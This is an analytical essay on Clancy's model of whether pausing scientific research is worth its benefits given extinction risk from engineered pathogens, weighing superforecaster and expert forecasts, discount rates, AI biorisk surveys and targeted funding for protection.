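If extinction is set aside, the benefits of science easily outweigh its dangers. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year if the superforecasters are right, and 48 times as much if the experts are right. A pause becomes worthwhile only if the added risk of death is above about 0.13% a year, which is equivalent to losing half of humanity every 380 years. That threshold is more than three times the experts' figure and about sixty times the superforecasters'.

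Extinction changes the result because it also destroys the long-run future. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the present world's total well-being. By his figures, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of these years, or 11 days, if the superforecasters are right, and about eight days if the experts are. The benefits are so small because the improvements are slight, arrive late and may never arrive.

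If *e* is the yearly risk of extinction, *F* the value of the future and *B* the benefit of a year of science, Clancy's formula is very close to the rule that science should pause if *eF* is greater than *B*.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly extinction risk, *e* | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Benefit of a year of science, *B* | 0.03 years | 0.021 years |
| Pause if the future is worth more than | 19,000 years | 95 years |

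(The formula assumes the danger has already begun. If it instead begins in 15 years, as the rest of the model assumes, the world has about a one-in-four chance of changing before then, and both thresholds rise by about a third.) A simpler model of health, which makes science more valuable, gives thresholds of about 91,000 and 470 years.

Many people who accept the experts' forecast should therefore favour a pause, since they probably expect more than a century of decent human life. Clancy reports that the economist Tyler Cowen expects a world of about ten billion people to last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view might favour or oppose a pause if the superforecasters are right. The threshold also depends on future wealth. If future people were on average ten times as rich as we are, each of their years would count for about 2.2 of ours, and the superforecasters'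 threshold would fall below 9,000 years.

The choice of discount rate can change whether a pause does more good than harm. If income keeps growing by 1% a year, the future is worth 95 years at a discount rate of 1.4% and 19,000 years at about 0.05%. In 2023 the US government recommended a rate of 1.1% for its longest-run decisions. That is low enough to favour a pause if the experts' forecast is right, but far too high to favour one if the superforecasters' forecast is right.

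If the future lasts a billion years, as in Bostrom's 2003 argument, even the tiny risk the superforecasters estimate is equivalent to losing about 1,600 years of present well-being. That is roughly 50,000 times the benefit of a year of science, so income and ordinary health hardly matter in the comparison.

### Whom to believe

Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants also had to predict what others would say, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction. The fifth of experts who predicted others' answers most accurately put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 32%. He also suspects that gloomy people are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The third of participants most worried about AI were also more worried about natural disasters, which have nothing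 to do with AI. They gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%.

These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a good record on short-term questions is little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked 38 questions with known answers and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. That error matters here because Clancy expects AI to make biological weapons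 easier to build.

The numbers are also fragile. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell from 0.1% before the tournament to 0.01% after it. Using the earlier figure would cut their threshold from 19,000 years to about 1,900. Hardly anyone has practice distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk, yet the case for a pause can depend on the difference.

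### Newer forecasts

More recent surveys cover smaller disasters than extinction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

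A laboratory trial then gave some reason for calm. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 153 novices spent eight weeks trying tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed the three main tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use language models from mid-2025. Superforecasters had expected 8% and 16% respectively, and virologists 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

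None of this changes Clancy's result for ordinary deaths. At a risk of 0.3% a year, an outbreak would have to kill about 44% of humanity on average to reach his break-even point, whereas the surveys count any outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The effect on extinction is harder to judge. If the whole danger in his model rose fivefold, in line with the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, the superforecasters' threshold would drop to about 3,500 years, and the experts' added risk of death would be about 0.19% a year. That added risk would justify a pause even for someone who placed no value on the long-run future. If the danger fell by a third, as the forecast did after the trial, the superforecasters' threshold would rise to about 28,000 years.

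But a pause helps only if it delays the danger. AI companies do most of their research outside the universities and public laboratories that Clancy has in mind. If biologists have already published what a terrorist needs and only better AI is missing, pausing biology won't delay the danger, and the world will lose a year of benefits.

### What the model leaves out

Clancy puts nuclear war, climate disaster and hostile AI into his 2% yearly chance of drastic change and assumes that a pause wouldn't affect them. The answer could easily depend on this assumption. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science would cancel its added danger from pathogens if it lowered the total risk of extinction from these other causes by only 1 in 625,000, perhaps through cleaner energy. It could also raise that risk by a larger amount if it led to another weapon sooner.

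Science can also reduce the biological danger. American medical research funding roughly follows the number of deaths each disease causes, and funding for infectious diseases rose sharply after AIDS appeared and again when governments feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers concerned Covid-19. The tournament's forecasts imply that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic will fall after 2050. Clancy infers that faster science might shorten the dangerous period, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models. But one extra year of science wouldn't shorten the period if it brought both its start and its end forward by a year. Research would have to stay faster, or the extra work would have to go into protection.

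Clancy's preferred model also leaves out radical enhancement. In it, medical progress gradually slows and nobody lives beyond 120. Suppose instead that a pause delayed a cure for ageing by a year, so that 62 million people died who would each otherwise have lived another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's 2026 argument. The loss would equal about 11 years of life for everyone now alive. Even a 1% chance of this loss would outweigh all the benefits in Clancy's model more than three times over. If the loss were certain, a pause would be worthwhile only if the future were worth at least about 48,000 years on the experts' figures, or nearly seven million on the superforecasters'. Bostrom's billion-year future would still justify a pause.

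Clancy concludes that there is only about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He multiplies a 25% chance that the experts are right by a 50% chance that a pause could still delay the danger and a 50% chance that faster science couldn't reduce it. He doesn't weigh this against the value of the future, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. Weighing it gives a threshold of roughly 2,000 years, or about 900 for someone who trusts the two groups of forecasters equally. That calculation counts only the cases in which science adds to the danger. By his odds, it is just as likely that the experts are right, a pause could delay the danger and faster science would reduce it. If science removed as much risk in those cases as it added in the others, the argument for a pause would disappear.

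### Redirecting science instead

A year's pause would also do little for safety. If the world has a 2% chance of changing drastically each year, the dangerous period lasts fifty years on average, so starting it a year later removes only about a fiftieth of the danger. A programme that cut the danger in each of those years by 2% would do as much good without giving up a year of science. The world spends roughly $357 billion a year on basic research, and a small part of that could pay for a lot of sewage monitoring and vaccine development.

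Ordinary improvements to science probably won't reduce the danger from engineered viruses enough to make up for its arriving a year early, so funders have to direct money to protection deliberately. Clancy estimates that a year of science lowers normal death rates by about 0.26%. If it lowered the danger from engineered viruses by the same proportion, that would be only about an eighth of the reduction needed.

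Some people doubt that anyone can steer research in this way. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that any attempt to keep them apart would probably fail within a decade. Clancy replies that keeping them apart for even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society and might bring better defences. A foundation that funds pandemic detection instead of faster research also does not change the speed of anyone else's research.

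He recommends pursuing both goals with separate policies, and would give somewhat more weight to faster science. Governments can do the same with climate change by cutting taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. Separate policies seem right for most research, since a better way to fund chemistry or materials science has little effect on pandemics. They don't work when a single project both advances knowledge and creates the danger. Clancy makes an exception for gain-of-function research, in which biologists study a pathogen by giving it new abilities, sometimes making it more dangerous. A funder of that research has to decide whether the experiment should go ahead at all.
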